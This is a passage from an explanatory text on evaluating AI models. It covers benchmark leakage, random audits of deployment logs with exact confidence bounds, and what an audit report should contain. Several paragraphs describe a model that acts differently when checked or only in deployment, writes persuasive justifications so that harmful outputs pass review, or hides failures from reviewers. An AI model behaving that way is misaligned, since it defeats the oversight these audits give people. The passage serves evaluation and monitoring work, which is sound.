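If two questions come from the same template and only one is published, a model that trains on it may also improve on the other. That would shrink the gap and hide the effect of publication. The team should keep each family of related questions in the same half, and the permutation test must then reassign whole families too.

The team can also use the private half to estimate how the model would have done if the team had published no items. If the model fails 36 of the 200 private items, the interval for its failure rate on all 400 is roughly 14% to 22%, provided that the published items did not help the model with the private ones.

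A small gap is weaker evidence. Both halves may have leaked, since anyone who tests a model over the internet sends the private items to its provider. The test may also be too weak to detect a modest effect. A team that tests 50 unaffected models at the 5% level should expect two or three false positives.

### Auditing deployment at random

An evaluator can avoid the gap between a benchmark and actual use by auditing a random sample of the inputs users have already sent, as with the law firm's past requests.

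Learning theory usually assumes that training data and deployment data come from the same distribution. Some AI alignment researchers argue that the assurance for a deployed model comes from checking its outputs at random, not from this assumption. A model may detect a difference between training and deployment and behave badly only in deployment, but a random check of the deployed outputs still measures the bad behaviour. Others reply that this is ordinary validation, because a random split makes the checked and unchecked outputs exchangeable, so the standard theorem applies. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since both sides accept that the bound can hold even when the training and deployment data differ.

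The idea extends to checks that take less effort than producing the right answer independently. The model could justify its output, or a second model could argue against it, and a person would decide whether the output is acceptable. This adds the assumption that any justification that convinces the person is correct. If the model can write persuasive justifications for harmful outputs, those outputs will pass the audit.

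The evaluator draws 600 of the 50,000 sessions in the company's log at random, and reviewers find no harmful advice in them. She can state with 95% confidence, using the exact calculation for zero failures, that at most 247 sessions in the log (0.49%) contained harmful advice.

That still permits about eight harmful sessions a day. If the reviewers notice only four out of five harmful sessions, the limit rises to about 310 harmful sessions. If the company repeats the audit every month and wants 95% confidence that all twelve limits in a year hold, a month with no harmful sessions found can only establish a limit of 0.9%.

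Rare catastrophes are the hardest case. If one session in the log had led to a disaster, the audit would have had a 1.2% chance of including it. If ten sessions had, the chance of including at least one would have been 11%, and raising that chance to 95% would have required auditing about 13,000 sessions. A random audit can put an upper bound on the failure rate, but it gives little protection when even one failure is unacceptable.

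The audit may also come too late. Reviewers read the sessions after users have acted on the advice, and the model may have changed since the sessions were logged. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) shortens the delay by auditing a moving window of recent inputs. The system labels a uniform random sample of the window and computes an upper limit on its error rate that remains valid under continuous checking. When the limit exceeds a threshold, the system stops answering alone and hands cases to people. This can end a run of failures, but it cannot undo the failures that triggered the handoff, and labels still take time to arrive.

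A model that can tell when it is being checked could behave well only then. Randomly choosing which sessions to check after they have ended prevents this, because the model has already acted. The protection disappears if reviewers rerun the inputs in a test environment or if checked sessions look different while they are in progress. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that if models recognise an evaluation and act on it, test results may no longer indicate how they behave in deployment. Even in a proper audit, a model that expects random checks may learn to hide its failures from reviewers, so the limit covers only failures that reviewers can recognise from the log.

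### What to report

Readers often cannot reconstruct how a published evaluation was done. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, fewer than a quarter stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. For the company's audit, a complete report would fit in eight lines:

- Pool: all sessions logged last month, with the fingerprint of the list.
- Selection rule: simple random sampling without replacement, with a public seed drawn after the list was final.
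- Unit: one session.
- n: 600 drawn, 600 graded, none missing.
- N: 50,000.
- Number of candidates compared: one, the deployed assistant.
- Interval method: exact hypergeometric upper limit, one-sided, 95% confidence.
- Target of the claim: the share of these 50,000 sessions that the reviewers would judge harmful under the written standard, excluding later sessions.
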